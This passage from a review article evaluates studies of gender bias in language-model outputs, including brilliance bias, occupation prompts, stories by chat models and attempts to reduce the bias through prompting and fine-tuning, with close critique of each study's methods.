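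Microsoft and Nvidia also repeated OpenAI's adjective test, using more prompts and reporting the results more usefully. OpenAI had listed only the words most skewed toward each gender, which did not show how much the descriptions had in common. For Megatron-Turing, almost 80 of the 100 most frequent adjectives were the same for women and men. The clearest exception was "beautiful", which was the second most frequent adjective for women but was not in the men's top 100. None of the ten most frequent adjectives that appeared on only one list described intelligence. The finding about women's appearance therefore held in a much larger model, and the test again showed no sign of a difference in intellect.

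More recent evidence on size is limited. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that, for most traits, GPT-4o's stories matched gender stereotypes identified by psychologists most closely, followed by stories from a model with 70 billion parameters. But GPT-4o's stories matched them least closely for assertiveness and indecisiveness. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and models from different developers differ in much besides size, so this ranking cannot show that size was the cause.

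### Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002

Shihadeh and colleagues reported brilliance bias in both davinci and text-davinci-002. Their study provides only weak evidence that training a model to follow instructions makes the bias worse, and no evidence that the bias persists as models grow.

The researchers treat the two models as an original and a version trained to follow instructions, and did not set out to compare sizes. The models may differ in more than that training. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists text-davinci-002 under GPT-3.5, separately from the GPT-3 models. If OpenAI built it on a newer base model, a difference between its stories and davinci's could come from the base model as well as the instruction training.

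The prompts also differed, since davinci continued statements about named people and text-davinci-002 responded to requests for stories. Given "Marcia is super smart", davinci produced something like a personal recommendation. A story needs a plot, and inventing something is an obvious plot for a genius. The request for a story may therefore partly explain why words for invention stand out in text-davinci-002's stories about men.

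Shihadeh and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 has a slightly stronger tendency to attribute greater accomplishments to men, because so many of its top words for men concern invention. Their lexicon scores do not rank the two models consistently, since the gap between women and men was wider for text-davinci-002 on power but wider for davinci on dominance.

The study supports a narrower claim, that instruction training did not remove every gender difference from stories about brilliant people. In text-davinci-002's stories, words for invention were still associated more with men. To find out whether the training strengthened or weakened the bias, the researchers would have had to give both models the same prompts, which was possible because text-davinci-002 could also continue "Chloe is a genius". They would also have needed the exact base model from which OpenAI made text-davinci-002.

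### How much the wording matters

In DeepMind's test of Gopher, the effect of model size depended on the wording of the prompt. With the template "The {occupation} was a", bias fell slightly as the model grew, but it did not fall with "The {occupation} is a". Testing only the first template could have led researchers to conclude that larger models are less biased. Measured bias was also substantially lower when the researchers counted only "male" and "female" than when they added words such as "husband", "wife", "guy" and "lady".

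Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, asked whether templates are a fair test at all. They worked with four versions of GPT-2 and compared templates such as "The tailor said that" with longer prompts adapted from Wikipedia. One of these reads "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where". For each prompt, they measured the gap between the probability that the next word was "he" and the probability that it was "she". They then replaced the profession in the template with "person" to see how much of the gap depended on it. The average gaps, in percentage points, were as follows:

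| Version of GPT-2 | Wikipedia sentences | Templates | Templates with "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled (the smallest) | 5.1 | 17.3 | 12.0 |
| Small | 6.0 | 16.4 | 12.6 |
| Medium | 4.2 | 14.2 | 8.0 |
| Large | 3.8 | 17.5 | 13.1 |

The gap was about three to five times as wide with templates as with Wikipedia sentences, and it did not grow steadily with model size in either case. More than half of the gap remained when the template mentioned no profession, so a template like this mostly measures a general preference for "he". The models showed this preference even without a prompt, when male pronouns were the most likely first word, followed by "they" and then female pronouns.

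The contrast between templates and natural sentences is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because the measured gap shrinks when both pronouns are unlikely. If "he" has a probability of 20% and "she" 10%, the gap is 10 points. If they have 2% and 1%, it is one point, although "he" is still twice as likely. Both pronouns can be unlikely in a natural sentence, such as one about tailors that breaks off at "where", because it can continue in many ways without a pronoun.

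In the results Alnegheimish and colleagues published for individual templates, the effect of wording depends on whether bias is measured by the gap between "he" and "she" or by their ratio. They conclude that templates ending in "because" are more biased than those ending in "that". The average gap is 2.6 times as wide for "because" (16.7 points against 6.4), but the average ratio of "he" to "she" is almost the same (2.5 against 2.3). "The {profession} slept because" has twice the gap of "The {profession} said that" but a lower ratio, 1.9 against 2.6. They also attribute the wider gap after "desired that" than after "wanted that" to the more masculine sound of "desired". That gap is nearly seven times as wide, but the ratio only rises from 2.0 to 2.4, so a simpler explanation is that pronouns seldom follow "wanted that".

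Even with ratios, the wording of the prompt still has some effect. "He" was 1.5 times as likely as "she" after "The {profession} cried because" and 4.0 times as likely after "The {profession} drove because". The professions were the same, so the difference must come from the verbs.

OpenAI's occupation score is based on ratios, so it avoids the first problem, but it comes from a single template. Its size (–1.11) could easily have been different if the template had used "is" instead of "was". The effect of adding "competent" is more reliable because it is a difference between two scores, but it could still vary between templates, and OpenAI reported it for only one.

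The brilliance study has a similar weakness, since every request to text-davinci-002 began with "Write a story about". In preliminary experiments on the tone of generated text, DeepMind's researchers got steadier results from using more templates with fewer outputs each than from generating many outputs from a few templates. This suggests that 20 different requests with 20 stories each would have been better than one request with 400.

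Prompts based on natural sentences also have limits. The Wikipedia prompt describes the job, so it still mentions clothing after "tailor" is replaced with "person". In the large version of GPT-2, this replacement widened the gap from 3.8 to 5.0 points. Alnegheimish and colleagues are cautious about calling either type of prompt more accurate. When the two disagree, the safest conclusion is one that holds for both, and here both made "he" more likely than "she".

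### Reading the completions instead of counting words

All of these tests reduce text to numbers. In 2022 a group in the Netherlands instead read GPT-3's completions closely, and published the results in 2023. They used critical discourse analysis, which looks for the assumptions about power that a text presents as common sense. The reader considers the connotations of words, clusters of near-synonyms, paired opposites, and anything the context would lead one to expect but the text leaves out.

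The researchers wrote seven sentence openings about strength, attractiveness, jobs, chores, intelligence, feelings and sensitivity. They combined each opening with eight groups: women, men, white people, people of color, and the four combinations of race and gender. This gave 56 prompts, such as "Some people are more intelligent than others. For example, men are…" The model completed each prompt once, at a temperature of 0.5.

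The completions about intelligence are the most relevant to brilliance. For men, the text first described intelligence as relative and subjective, then stated that some experts consider men more intelligent on average, citing test scores and men's success in universities and business. For women, it described intelligence as highly subjective and made no comparable case. Across the eight groups, the researchers found that the text gave reasons for claims of superior intellect or development only when those claims favored men, white people or white men. Claims that ranked another group higher were either unsupported or retracted.

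A word count could easily miss that one completion supplies evidence for a ranking while the other declines to rank. Both contain "intelligence" and "subjective", and a lexicon for intellect might give them similar scores. Close reading also revealed a contrast in the completions about jobs. The model described women as housewives who mostly do low-skilled work and men as breadwinners who mostly do skilled work. It then used the same sentence to call each the head of the household.

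According to the earlier thesis on which the article is based, OpenAI's website displayed a warning when its filter judged a completion "sensitive" or "unsafe". Most of the completions were marked sensitive, apparently simply because they mentioned race or gender. A completion that ranked races by intelligence in a calm, matter-of-fact tone received only this milder warning. The filter thus gave harmless and harmful text the same label, and openly abusive language was more likely to be marked unsafe.

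One completion per prompt is only anecdotal evidence. Suppose 30% of completions about men and 30% of those about women included a claim of superior intelligence. A single pair of completions would still include the claim for the man and not for the woman 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). The researchers ran each prompt only once to avoid picking the outputs that suited them, which is a sensible precaution. They also say that recording the completions word for word neutralizes the variation between them, but an exact record of one completion gives no information about the others.

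The prompts also encouraged the comparisons that the researchers criticized. "Some people are more intelligent than others. For example, men are…" is hard to complete without ranking men above someone, as the researchers acknowledge. This problem affects all the groups equally, so it cannot explain why the completions justified the ranking for some groups and not others. But it makes the completions poor evidence of what GPT-3 would write unprompted.

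It is also not entirely clear which model they tested. They call it "Da Vinci" and describe it as the most capable of the GPT-3 series, which in 2022 could have meant davinci or text-davinci-002. Several completions begin by saying that there is no definitive answer to "this question", although the prompt is an unfinished sentence. This is typical of a model trained to respond to instructions. If the model was text-davinci-002, the results should be compared with others for that model rather than with the 2021 study of stories.

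The article concludes that GPT-3 significantly exacerbates social biases. Showing this would require a measure of bias in comparable human writing, such as the novels that Lucy and Bamman compared with the model's stories. The thesis included a small survey in which people completed the same sentences. Most of them wrote neutral answers, whereas GPT-3 often began neutrally and then took a side. But the respondents knew that the survey was about social bias, which gave them a reason to be careful.

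Reading the completions suggests that GPT-3 produces reasons for men's superiority more often than for women's, and counting could test this. Researchers could generate several hundred completions for each group, hide the group's name, and have two people independently mark whether each completion includes reasons for a ranking. This would estimate how often the pattern occurs while still examining the arguments in the text.

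### What can still be checked

Researchers can no longer run that experiment on the original models through OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI announced that its older completion models would be unavailable from January 4, 2024. A reminder to customers, reproduced in the forum post *PSA*, listed both davinci and text-davinci-002. Microsoft, which sold access to the same models, planned to keep existing installations running until mid-2024.

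OpenAI offered davinci-002 as a substitute for davinci, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a substitute for text-davinci-002. Despite its name, davinci-002 is neither of the audited models. OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes it as a replacement for the original base models and gives its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, more than a year after the release of GPT-3, so its training text must be different. A test on davinci-002 could show whether a similar model has a similar bias, but a different result would not prove the original finding wrong.

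The loss matters most for OpenAI's occupation test, which used probabilities that could come only from the model. No one can now work out which occupations shifted when the prompt included "competent", or repeat the test with "brilliant".

The brilliance study's results are easier to check because its texts are online. Other researchers could compare women with men directly, and could check whether the words for invention come from all four of text-davinci-002's prompts about men or mainly from one. For davinci, there should be 160 texts for each name, enough to see whether the stories about Emma differ more from those about Noah than from those about Peggy.

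The saved texts cannot make up for the missing control, or show what the models would have written at another temperature or in response to a differently worded prompt. The completions from the discourse analysis are available from its researchers on request, but there is only one per prompt, so they can only be reinterpreted.

The tests on GPT-2, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5 are much easier to repeat because anyone can download and run those models. Both Tal and colleagues and Alnegheimish and colleagues also published their code.

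## Stories by later chat models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers later audited stories by newer models, most of them built for chat. The main studies cover more than half a million stories and examine how often a model makes a character a woman when the prompt leaves the choice open, and how it portrays women and men. These are separate questions because a model could make nine in ten leads female and still describe most of them by their looks.

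### Leads with a job

In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) had ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) write about "a day in the life" of someone in each of 66 occupations, without indicating the character's gender in the prompt. Half of the jobs were typically male and half typically female, according to ratings from people whom psychologists had earlier asked whether someone in each job was more likely to be a man or a woman. Spillner inferred the lead's gender from the most frequent pronoun in each story. This method is crude, but nearly all the stories had a single named lead who appeared at the start, and it was right for all 90 stories in a manual check.

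Women led 66% of the stories, including 97% of those about doctors. They also led at least 80% of the stories about lawyers, dentists, astronauts and research scientists, all of which people associate more with men. Stories about professors, executives and pilots were split almost evenly between women and men. But carpenters, butchers, bartenders and computer programmers were men even more often than people's gender ratings of those jobs would suggest.

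Women led 66% of the stories in Spillner's totals because they led almost every story about typically female jobs. ChatGPT did not prefer women for every job, and men led about two-thirds of the stories about typically male ones. The totals include 27 stories per job, with 891 stories about typically male jobs and 891 about typically female jobs. Nearly all of the 609 male leads were in stories about typically male jobs, and about three-quarters of the female leads were in stories about typically female jobs such as nurse and housekeeper.

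*More Women, Same Stereotypes* tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote 75 story openings about each of 106 occupations. The prompt asked for the main character's full name, and a program inferred the gender from the name, with 98.77% accuracy in a check of 3,000 stories. Women typically made up between 65% and a little over 80% of a model's leads. They reached 80% in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. (In each model on its own, more than half of the occupations passed this mark for women, so the 35 are presumably those on which the models agreed.)

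Although the models shifted jobs in general toward women, the order of the jobs remained mostly conventional. The researchers ranked the occupations from most female to most male in each model's stories, then compared the ranking with people's ratings and with the US workforce. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of job pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with the ratings (about 78% of pairs in the same order) and 0.54 with the workforce (about 77%).

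The researchers conclude that the models follow stereotypes more closely than real employment. All ten did so, but by an average of only about four percentage points of pairs. The workforce data are also less detailed, because US statistics combine some jobs that people rated separately, such as writer and author. The evidence that the models follow both stereotypes and employment is much stronger than the evidence that they follow stereotypes more closely.

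Other studies also found a lean toward women, though not always a large one. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports that models describing imaginary workers often overrepresented women in high-status professions. In the stories examined by *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), the lean was slight, with a ratio of 1.07, where 1 would match US census figures. ChatGPT 4's fictional students in that study leaned male instead.

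Male characters outnumbered female ones in the stories that Lucy and Bamman collected from GPT-3 in 2021. Later studies of stories about people with jobs have not found the same result. The findings are only loosely comparable, because Lucy and Bamman counted every character in continuations of novels, while the later studies counted only main characters whose jobs were given in the prompt.

### Stories for toddlers and stories about animals

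Prompts that mention no job can give the opposite result. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* includes 28,668 stories that five models wrote when asked only for one or two paragraphs in words a three-year-old would understand. The researchers counted all gendered words, including names and pronouns, without identifying a main character, and subtracted the female share from the male share in each story. The average difference for GPT-4o was 0.43, so about 72% of the gendered words were male. Three other models averaged between 0.39 and 0.47. The smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, averaged –0.06, and human readers gave its stories the lowest ratings for quality.

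When the prompt also included a trait, such as "caring" or "reckless", GPT-4o's difference fell to 0.28. The researchers conclude that adding a trait reduces the bias. But the prompts with a trait also specified that the story should be about humans, unlike the plain prompt. Stories for toddlers are often about animals, so ruling animals out may have caused some of the fall.

The gender balance could change greatly when the character was an animal. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the start of a story in which a talking animal announces that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They collected 23,800 stories, using seven animals and four destinations. The animal was female in 2.2% of the stories and male in 40.6%. In the rest, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. For comparison, 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data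 journalism site, had completed nearly the same story.

| Writer | Male | Female | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% |
| People (river only) | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

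In stories about an animal going to a river, the models made the animal female 2.8% of the time, roughly one-fifth as often as people did. The paper says the models were six times less likely than people to make the animal female, but the models' stories were not all about the river, while the people's were. The models also made the animal male about 20% less often than people did, in 31.6% of their river stories, because they often wrote "it" where people would have written "he" or "she". Among animals with a gender, 92% were male in the models' river stories, compared with 75% in people's.

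### Three results from one model

Three of these studies included GPT-4o, so differences between models cannot explain why the results conflict, unless the researchers used very different versions of it.

| Study | What the prompt requested | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| *More Women, Same Stereotypes* | A story opening about a person with a given job, including a full name | Share of men 19 percentage points lower than in the US workforce, averaged over jobs |
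| *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* | A very simple story for a small child | 72% of gendered words male |
| Finkley and colleagues | Up to three sentences about a talking animal | 40% male, 3% female, 57% no gender |

Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the conflict. A job implies a human adult, and a request for a full name practically forces the model to choose a gender, whereas a three-sentence story about a rabbit can just use "it". Unlike a rabbit going to a river, a job also brings in whatever the model has learned about women and men at work, including any corrections its developer made.

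Results also depend on whether a study counts lead characters or gendered words. A story about a girl with a father and two brothers has a female lead, but most of its gendered words could be male.

GPT-3.5 also produced conflicting results. In Spillner's study, women were the main characters in two-thirds of its stories. Huang and colleagues, who compared GPT-3.5 with human writers, gave it story ideas from an internet forum. When an idea was in the first or second person, the model usually wrote a third-person story, and more often about a man than about a woman. An audit that uses one kind of prompt therefore can't establish whether a model generally writes more about women or men.

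### Whether developers adjusted the models

Several researchers suspect that developers tried to correct a bias toward men and went too far. Spillner points out that the jobs in which ChatGPT reversed the stereotype, such as doctor and lawyer, tend to be high-status and common examples in discussions of gender bias. Spillner hypothesizes that the people who rated responses during the model's training may have favored those with female doctors without considering female carpenters. Another of Spillner's hypotheses is that ChatGPT learned the pattern from short stories published online.

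*More Women, Same Stereotypes* tests the hypothesis by giving its prompt to GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI built before training on human ratings became common. Men led 82% of its stories, as the hypothesis predicts, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text. A better test would compare one model before and after training on human ratings. Meta and Google have released Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 in both forms, but the study reports results for only one form of each.

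Finkley and colleagues think developers have almost certainly adjusted how models write stories about people with jobs, and they chose animals partly because they expected no such adjustment there. After finding so many animals without a gender, they speculate that developers use neutral wording as a safeguard against bias. Both ideas can be right only if the safeguard is a general tendency to avoid gender that carried over to animals. Stories about people show little sign of this tendency, at least in GPT-3.5, where only two of the 1,782 lead characters in Spillner's totals had no clear gender. A simpler explanation is that English speakers often call animals "it". Nearly half of the human writers either did this or repeated the animal's name instead of using a pronoun.

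OpenAI's models also don't seem to be moving steadily toward neutral wording. GPT-5.1 gave the animal a gender more often than the older GPT-4o did, and that gender was nearly always male.

### How GPT-3.5 portrays its leads

Finkley and colleagues cite research by Mickel and others, which found that models still described women and men differently even when their output included more women.

The closest successor to the 2021 study of GPT-3 is the work by Huang and colleagues on GPT-3.5. They took 97,219 story ideas from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. For each idea, GPT-3.5 wrote roughly two 500-word stories at a temperature of 0.95, with instructions to write something that other Reddit users would like. Huang and colleagues compared these 206,226 stories with 272,600 by the forum's users. They defined the lead as the most frequently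 mentioned character, and counted a lead as female only if all the character's pronouns were female, and as male only if all were male.

For the main scores, the researchers used the program COMeT to infer traits from events, then rated those traits on six qualities. The table gives the average for female leads minus the average for male leads, in standard deviations.

| Quality | GPT-3.5 | Human writers |
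|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Valence (how pleasant) | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Arousal (how energetic) | –0.13 | –0.08 |
| Power | –0.15 | –0.07 |
| Dominance | –0.08 | –0.06 |
| Intellect | –0.07 | –0.04 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that the two sets of stories have similar biases, but every gap is wider for GPT-3.5. This looks like the exaggeration of human bias that Lucy and Bamman did not find in GPT-3. Some of the difference may come from the story ideas, though. When an idea mentioned a man or a woman, GPT-3.5 usually kept that gender for the lead, while the forum users changed it more often. If ideas about women tend to involve romance and ideas about men tend to involve war, GPT-3.5's women would stay in the romances, while the forum users' women would be more evenly spread. Comparing female and male leads from the same idea, as Lucy and Bamman did with their matched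 stories, would remove this effect.

Of the GPT-3 findings, those on appearance and power recur most clearly in a later model. Both studies found that female leads score higher on appearance and lower on power than male leads, using word lists taken largely from the research on Wattpad stories. The gaps are modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen female lead in GPT-3.5's stories would outscore a randomly chosen male lead on appearance about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

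The gap on intellect is even smaller. A randomly chosen male lead would outscore a randomly chosen female lead about 53% of the time. The word list also marks whether a trait concerns intellect but not whether it is flattering, so a story that implies a man is foolish might raise his score.

The GPT-3.5 study still adds evidence on the earlier conflict over intellect, in which the words describing GPT-3's characters showed no reliable difference but the traits inferred from GPT-2's stories favored men. It applied both methods to the same stories. With inferred traits, men scored slightly higher on intellect, by 0.07. When the researchers instead scored the verbs and adjectives in the text, they report that the differences in valence, arousal, dominance and appearance persisted, but they do not list intellect. This fits the idea that stories imply men's intellect more than they state it, though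 such a small gap is weak evidence.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Muthukumarana and colleagues tested a broader range of models, 16 in all, from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In their prompt, a narrator such as a mother, an uncle or a teacher asks for a bedtime story of 100 to 200 words for a girl or a boy and mentions the family's roots in a particular country. Combining 12 narrators with 35 countries gave 420 versions of the request. Each model responded to every version five times for a girl and five times for a boy, and 62,873 usable stories remained after the researchers removed refusals and failures. This design partly overcomes the weakness of audits that use a single prompt, although all the versions follow one template.

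The researchers counted words from existing lists, with these results per 1,000 words. The last column adjusts for differences between models, narrators and countries.

| Kind of word | For daughters | For sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and taking charge) | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion (warmth toward others) | 49.3 | 46.0 | –6.7% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | –14.4% |
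| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | –3.7% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the models, the stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words with every narrator and every country. One model produced too few usable stories to judge. In the other 15, the ratio of agency words to communion words was higher for sons, and the difference was significant in 14. It was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the ratio was about 49% higher for sons.

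The differences are too small to notice in a single story. At the average length, every two stories for sons contain about one extra ability word.

The word count used to measure ability had almost no correlation with human readers' judgments of how capable the characters are, so the result on ability does not bear directly on intellect. The researchers therefore treat their results mainly as differences in vocabulary. GPT Astra-6, a newer model than those that wrote the stories, agreed only weakly with the readers, scoring between 0.18 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge therefore could not easily replace the readers.

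The extra words for ability and assertiveness in the stories for sons might come from the plots. Words for immoral behavior were also 19% more frequent in these stories, which could mean that they have more villains. A story about outwitting a villain needs words for cleverness and courage, whatever the hero's gender.

The lower rate of family words in stories for sons is consistent with the 2021 finding that GPT-3 wrote more about family when the lead was female. The sizes of the two differences can't be compared, because the 2021 study measured the topic's share of the whole story and grouped stories by the lead's gender, while the later study counted words from a list and grouped stories by the listener's gender.

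### Intellect and achievement

None of these studies requested stories about geniuses, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether later models repeat the brilliance study's best-supported result, that text-davinci-002 associated men with invention.

In GPT-3.5's stories, women led at least 80% of those about research scientists, and the split among professors was close to even. This suggests that the model did not simply treat brilliance as male, although most of its computer programmers were men. If training did correct how the model portrays certain jobs, it may not have changed the association between men and the word "genius". The count also covers only who has the job, and female scientists may discover less in their stories than male scientists do.

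A second source is *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, which tested, among other traits, logic and strategic thinking, both of which psychologists have linked to male stereotypes. The researchers compared each story about a trait with the average for stories the same model wrote without a specified trait. Across the five models, 57% of the stories about logic and 64% of those about strategic thinking were more male than that average.

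The researchers' chance level of 50% is the wrong benchmark when the plain stories skew toward one gender. In GPT-4o's plain stories, 72% of gendered words are male. If each story contained only male words or only female words, 72% of the stories would be more male than the average for these stories, even with no trait in the prompt.

Comparing traits with one another avoids this problem. Stories about logic were more male than average 57% of the time, compared with 31% for stories about caring. But the figure was also 57% for stories about indecisiveness, which the researchers class as a female stereotype. The study also can't show whether the logical character was the boy or the girl, because it counts gendered words across the whole story.

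*Experimental Narratives* comes closer to the subject of invention, because its prompts are about a human who creates an artificial human, and the creator or someone else falls in love with the creation. Every story turned out to involve a scientific or technological project. The 80 stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more progressive about gender roles than 250 stories that people had written from the same prompts. That is encouraging, but all the stories follow one basic plot, and the prompts do not describe the creator as brilliant.

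The result most like the one on GPT-3 comes from letters of recommendation rather than fiction. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* summarizes an experiment in which Wan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and another chat model, Alpaca, write them. The letters more often described women as kind or great to work with, and men as experts or standouts in their industry. Reference letters normally praise the candidate whatever their gender, so the difference was in the kind of praise, as it was in the stories about brilliant women and men. These letters can also affect whether someone gets a job.

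## Attempts to reduce the bias, and what remains inside models

In 2022, two research groups tried to make GPT-3's text less stereotyped. One group found that an instruction in the prompt could change the gender the model gave to people in various jobs. The other found that similar instructions barely changed the wording of job advertisements, but that further training on a small set of real advertisements did change it. Since then, researchers have asked whether newer models that give fair answers have lost their stereotyped associations or only stopped expressing them openly.

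### Telling GPT-3 not to stereotype

Mattern, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Stereotypes in Language Models*, gave text-davinci-001, the predecessor of text-davinci-002, a person's job and measured which gender the model produced. This kind of prompt, like "The genius was a", supplies the stereotyped job or trait and leaves the gender open. They prefer it to prompting with a gender and measuring the stereotype, because people can express a stereotype in countless ways and a model's probability for any one sentence depends partly on its wording. Only a few English words reveal a person's gender right after "I recently met a plumber", so researchers can add up the probabilities of nearly all of them.

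For each job, the researchers added up the probabilities of the male, female and neutral words separately, then divided each sum by the total:

share of gender g = P(g) / [ P(male) + P(female) + P(neutral) ]

If the next word has a 40% probability of being "He", 4% of being "She" and 6% of being "They", the three words' shares of their combined 50% are 80%, 8% and 12%.

Three of their four prompts led to a pronoun in this way. With no further instruction, the female share averaged 89.5% for jobs that mostly women do in the United States, such as nurse and secretary, and 6.4% for jobs that mostly men do, such as plumber and pilot. Women's actual shares of those jobs average 89.2% and 5.6%. The model's shares were far from an even split but, on average, very close to those in the workforce.

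The researchers then added one of six instructions. Two were abstract, two mentioned jobs, and two also told the model how to write. The table gives the shares of "he", "she" and "they" in percent, with the instructions paraphrased.

| Instruction | Mostly male jobs (he / she / they) | Mostly female jobs (he / she / they) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 / 6 / 9 | 6 / 90 / 4 |
| Imagine a world without gender bias | 58 / 21 / 21 | 5 / 82 / 13 |
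| Do not think in gender stereotypes | 75 / 15 / 10 | 6 / 88 / 6 |
| Assume that all genders are equally common in all jobs | 35 / 30 / 35 | 2 / 68 / 30 |
| Remember that many women do "male" jobs and many men do "female" ones | 50 / 47 / 3 | 5 / 93 / 1 |
| Do not assume the typical gender, and use all pronouns equally | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 5 / 95 |
| Assume an equal distribution, and write about all genders equally often | 6 / 4 / 90 | 1 / 29 / 70 |

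Concrete instructions had the largest effect, but not the one they asked for. Told to use all pronouns equally, the model used almost nothing but "they". Only the instruction to assume that all genders are equally common produced something like an even split, and only for mostly male jobs. (Mattern and colleagues' text credits this result to the mostly female jobs, which contradicts their table.)

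The instructions also worked in only one direction. Several of them made the model more likely to call a plumber "she", but none made it more likely to call a nurse "he". Even the reminder that many men do "female" jobs slightly raised the female share for those jobs. The later shift toward female leads in stories by chat models was similarly one-sided.

Most of the effects faded when three generic questions and answers came between the instruction and the request. In mostly male jobs, the reminder about women and men in each other's jobs raised the share of "she" to 47% when it came directly before the request, but to only 9% when the questions and answers separated them.

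The fourth prompt asked for a one-word answer giving the gender of someone in the job. Without further instruction, the model answered "female" slightly more often than "male" (55% to 45%), even for mostly male jobs. When the researchers told it to imagine a world without gender bias, 98% of the probability went to neutral answers such as "non-binary". With the same instruction, "they" had a share of only 21% when the model was describing someone. Testing the instruction only with the direct question would therefore have greatly overestimated its effect on the model's writing.

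Mattern and colleagues also read some of the model's longer texts. Apart from the words for gender, they found no difference between texts written with and without the instructions. One text written with the instructions described a mechanical engineer as a woman who works hard, keeps trying to improve her skills, helps others and is a great leader. This pleased the researchers, who had worried that the model would write about gender stereotypes instead of the engineer. The finding is less encouraging for brilliance bias, because an instruction could make the genius in a story a woman without changing how she uses her genius.

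### Job advertisements

Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022), in *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*, looked at the wording of whole texts. They gave a version of GPT-3 nine neutral requests, such as "Write a job ad for a carpenter", and nine that mentioned fairness. One of the fairness requests asked for an ad that would appeal equally to men and women, and another described the employer as focused on hiring minority groups. For each request, the model wrote 40 ads for each of 15 jobs. The paper's title comes from an ad that began "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed".

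To score an ad, the researchers counted four kinds of words: masculine-themed words from earlier research on ads that discouraged women, superlatives, words listed as male-leaning in an existing lexicon, and words rated high for pleasantness, energy or dominance. They divided each count by the length of the ad and averaged the results. A higher score means the ad has more wording that researchers associate with men.

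They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, in this case real ads from a British job site. They fine-tuned the model once on all the ads, once on the tenth with the lowest bias scores for each job, and once on the tenth with the highest. The table compares each result with the ads GPT-3 wrote after neutral requests.

| Ads | Number of training ads | Change in bias score |
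|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with fairness requests | none | –1.3% |
| Real ads | – | –15.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on all real ads | 1,163 | –17.1% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the least biased ads | 127 | –41.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the most biased ads | 125 | +9.0% |

The fairness requests made no significant difference overall. Borchers and colleagues describe the average result as marginally worse than with neutral requests, while their table shows it as marginally better, but the difference is close to zero either way. The requests did produce a small but significant improvement for jobs that the model associated with men. Results also varied considerably between requests, and the one about hiring minority groups produced the least biased ads.

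Part of the effect of fine-tuning comes from a change in style. The model trained on all the ads ended up with about the same score as the real ads, so it may have learned to write like them. The average length of its ads grew from 82 words to 260, and they included details such as salaries and duties. Because the score is a share of all the words, adding practical details can lower it without removing any masculine words.

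The choice of training examples evidently changed the wording of the ads. Style cannot easily explain the gap of about 51 percentage points between the models trained on the least and most biased ads, because both wrote realistic ads. In a sample of 30 ads from each model, human judges mistook 100% and 90%, respectively, for real ads.

The researchers acknowledge that they used the same score to choose the training ads and to evaluate the result. A model trained on ads with few words from certain lists will learn to use few of those words, but it might still describe the ideal carpenter as a man in ways the lists do not cover. They also did not test whether the new ads would attract more women, which is the practical reason for changing them.

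### Changing the gender and changing the description

Instructions could reduce bias in Mattern and colleagues' study but hardly did in Borchers and colleagues', mainly because the two studies measured different things. Mattern and colleagues measured gender words, and their most effective instructions told the model to treat genders or pronouns equally. Borchers and colleagues scored job ads, which seldom contain a "he" or "she" that the model could replace. To make an ad less masculine by their score, the model would have had to choose different adjectives and verbs throughout, and the requests did not name any words to avoid.

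The two studies largely agree that the content of the texts changed little. Mattern and colleagues saw no change apart from the gender words, and Borchers and colleagues measured very little change in the wording. Similarly, Lucy and Bamman found in 2021 that prompts with high-power verbs did not give characters more power. Neither 2022 study tried a request that lists the kinds of words to avoid, so it is unclear whether GPT-3 could not change its descriptions on request or only needed more specific directions.

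In the abstract of their 2022 Santa Clara University thesis, Troske, Gonzalez and Lawson introduce Brilliance-Equalizer, a tool they say can counter brilliance bias in combination with any generative model. The abstract does not explain how the tool works and reports no test of it. To work with any model, it presumably has to change the prompt or edit the finished text, since it cannot rely on retraining one particular model. If it changes the prompt, the 2022 results suggest that it might change who the genius is more easily than what the genius achieves. A useful test would compare inventions and victories in stories about women and men, with and without the tool.

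### Associations in models that pass fairness tests

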